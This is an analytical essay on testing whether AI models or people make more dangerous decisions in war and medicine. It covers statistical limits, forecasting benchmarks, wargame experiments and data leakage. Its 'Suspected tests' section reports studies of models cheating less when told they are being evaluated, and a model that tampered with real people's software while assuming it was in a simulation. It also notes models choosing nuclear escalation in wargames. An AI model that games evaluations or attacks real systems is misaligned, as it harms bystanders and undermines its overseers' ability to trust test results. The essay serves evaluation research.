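People can easily read too much into a trial that produces no disasters. If each case has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three.

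After 1,000 cases without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. After 9,400, it could be about 1 in 3,100, which would mean about 320 disasters a year among a million patients. The strictest level on the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce permits failure on 0.001% to 0.01% of occasions. Showing that a system fails less than 0.01% of the time takes 30,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 0.001% of the time takes 300,000. A single failure in *n* cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.01% would then take about 47,000 cases.

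The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the system will handle later. Asking a model one question 1,000 times gives a good estimate of how it answers that question, but counts as a single case under the rule. The rule also applies to doctors, few of whom see 30,000 comparable patients in a career.

### Why war allows no such trial

Suppose that 1% of serious crises between nuclear powers lead to nuclear war when people make the decisions, and that 0.5% would if models made them. By the same formula, a trial would need about 4,700 crises in each group. At one crisis a year, it would take 9,400 years, and about 47 of the crises handled by people would lead to nuclear war.

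More crises would not settle the comparison, because each one involves at least two states, and a rival that knew a model was in charge might behave differently. The outcome would then depend on the rival's beliefs as well as on the model's judgement. No government would choose at random whether a person or a model commands its nuclear weapons.

The human record is too small to support much of a comparison. Even if people have stopped five out of five serious false alarms, the exact 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 45%.

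Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, each of which tests part of the judgement.

### Forecasting questions

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, and the answer to a question about next month cannot be in any model's training text. Tetlock and Friedman found that experts and officials were overconfident, so the natural human baseline is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

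In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

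ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices. In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on these. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events, which makes them more relevant to war. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

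The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the current questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that employs many superforecasters, objects that they mostly worked alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also objects to the questions. One of the supposed market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is quite different from judging whether a rival state is bluffing.

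Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the frozen human baseline is correct. Its suggestion that AI systems may be copying is also reasonable, since GPT-4.5's forecasts in an earlier test had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A model that copies the market will do well where there is a good market, but a cabinet may have no market to consult about a rival's secret plans.

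Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also raises the possibility of luck, since with many systems entering, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. If 20 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Luck less convincingly explains why 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard for dataset questions.

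The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by running new contests between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots could not copy them. In the spring 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots faced ten professionals on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest scores, published on December 1. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

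| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Human professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In a separate contest, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

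The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions, and presumably better than most officials. But a leader deciding whether to mobilise needs to know what will happen if the army mobilises. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

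A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. Suppose half of all crises are dangerous and lead to war 40% of the time, while the other half are mild and lead to war 5% of the time. Governments mobilise in 80% of the dangerous crises and 10% of the mild ones, and mobilising has no effect on the outcome. War will then follow 36% of mobilisations but only 11% of decisions not to mobilise. A leader given these two correct figures could wrongly conclude that mobilising triples the risk of war.

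The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload from a saved position and replay with one thing changed. They can therefore observe what happens both with and without the change, but only within the game.

Forecasting scores also barely change when a forecaster is wrong about a very rare event. If the chance of nuclear use is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will have a Brier score only 0.00008 worse, on average, than one who says 1%. No tournament could detect that difference, even though the first forecaster has understated the expected loss tenfold. Forecasting is the best of the substitutes because its answers can be checked, but it tests only one of the abilities that a decision about war requires.

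### Past crises and expert answers

Researchers could give people and models the file on an old crisis as it stood on a particular day, without anything learned later. They could then score both on the many factual questions that the archives have since settled, such as whether Iraq had chemical weapons or whether China would enter the Korean War. But as with the unordered scan, the archives cannot show whether another decision would have turned out better.

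Deleting the end of a historical account doesn't remove all the later information. Memoirs and official histories are written afterwards, so they can give away the outcome, as doctors' notes did in the chest-pain records. Even the choice of which documents to keep can reveal what turned out to matter. Little-known crises with newly released records would make the best material.

Another option is to put identical nuclear scenarios to models and to experienced officials. Jensen and colleagues have already written 151 such scenarios, but a human baseline is still missing. They drew partly on scholarship and data about real disputes, but generalised each scenario so that it no longer described a particular case, which should make recall less of a problem. Military officers who reviewed a subset judged all of them valid.

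Such a study is feasible. About 680 independent answers from each group are enough to distinguish a 15% rate of choosing nuclear threats or nuclear use from a 10% rate, though the study would need somewhat more if each official answered several scenarios. The precautions Jensen and colleagues took with models, such as shuffling the options and varying the countries, make sense with people too. Asking the officials again some months later would also measure how often they change their advice.

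Surveying officials would show whether models are more aggressive than they are, but not which of them is right. If officials chose nuclear threats half as often as the models, the result could be read as evidence that the models are reckless or that the officials are timid. Officials may also be calmer when filling in a survey than in a crisis.

### League and Dawson's experiments

League and Dawson propose three experiments, in order of priority, to find out why models escalate in wargames.

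The proposed experiment would begin with one unchanging model in one scenario. The model would either pick moves from a menu or write its own, and the rules would either set a goal or let the model choose one, giving four versions of the game. The proposal's estimate of a few hundred runs is realistic. If a goal set by the rules raised nuclear use from 30% to 50% of games, about 90 runs of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, or about 360 runs in total.

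Next they would look for the point at which a model stops repeating history and starts responding to the game. They would start with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly and change it gradually until the model departs from what happened. They would also vary how much the model knows about the state of the game, because they expect a better-informed model to repeat less history.

The last and most expensive of the proposed experiments would repeat the work on many models to see whether any finding applies to language models in general. If none does, every new model will need its own tests.

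The experiment on goals should come first, as they suggest, because it is cheap and could show whether earlier results came from the models or from the games. But all three experiments involve only models, so none can show whether models are more dangerous than people. Human teams would have to play at least the versions with and without a stated goal. If the goal raised nuclear use from 20% to 60% of games, roughly 20 human games of each version would be enough to detect the difference, which would be expensive but possible.

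Elsewhere in the same article, League and Dawson do recommend comparing models with human players and with mathematically optimal play. In Fearon's example, a state that doesn't know its rival's costs can safely demand $60 or gamble on $90. To maximise its expected gain, it should gamble only when the rival is more than 50% likely to have high costs. Researchers could vary that probability and see when people and models switch to the gamble. This test has a correct answer only because the game specifies everything that is uncertain in a real crisis.

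### Memorised cases

A model may do well on an old case because its training text contained the outcome. Web searches cause a similar problem when they return pages written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better) on questions whose answers were already public. Its developers acknowledged possible leakage, though they found it in only 1.65% of search results. The later results on live questions are more convincing because the answers were not yet available to leak.

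The simplest way to prevent recall of known outcomes is to test on new patients and future events. For historical crises, researchers can change a decisive fact and give the altered versions to both models and people.

### Suspected tests

Models can also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

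A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which saying they were in a test had little effect on models' behaviour. But recent models may be different. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic, in its audit of Mythos 5.2, linked such awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

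*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly, using a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The related model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, but the method is good, and researchers could easily apply it to nuclear scenarios.

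Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A model might therefore launch missiles in a wargame but not in a real crisis, or show restraint only in safety tests.

A model can also mistake reality for a simulation, and an adviser that might mistake a real war for an exercise is dangerous whatever its intentions. During a UK government test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it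 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

Hospitals can largely avoid this problem by running the trial on real patients within the ordinary records system. The model may still treat a case as a test, but the same cues will be present in normal use. This remedy isn't available for wargames. Human players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson think players are more inclined to act in a game than they would be in reality. The human baseline is therefore distorted too, and nobody knows whether it is distorted more or less than the model's results.

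### Results that would favour each answer

In medicine, the deciding result would be the difference in serious harm between patients whose tests the model chose and those whose tests doctors chose. If the whole confidence interval showed more harm under the model, the model would be more dangerous for patients like those in the trial, and if it showed less, the doctors would be. If the interval included zero and stayed within the margin agreed in advance, hospitals could reasonably choose on cost. An interval too wide to exclude a serious difference in either direction would not show which was more dangerous.

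Good average accuracy should not reassure a hospital if the model's few errors were all of one kind, such as missing heart attacks in women without chest pain, because every hospital using the model would then fail the same patients. If doctors advised by the model did better than doctors or the model alone, it would hardly matter which of the two was more dangerous.

For war, the evidence would have to come from several substitutes for real cases, taken together. Models would look more dangerous if they recommended nuclear force more often than experienced officials with the same information and goal, and kept doing so when researchers changed the wording and the model. It would also be strong evidence against the models if their advice stayed the same when a decisive fact changed, unless the officials failed in the same way. People would look more dangerous if the officials escalated more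 under those conditions, made worse conditional forecasts, and contradicted themselves more often when asked again.

The results could easily be mixed. Models might forecast better than officials but still escalate more when told to win, which would be a reason to ask them for probabilities but not for recommendations. Bad results would be more informative than good ones. Officials would have good reason not to rely on a model that repeatedly chose nuclear war in realistic simulations, but a model that never did so might have held back only because it detected the test.
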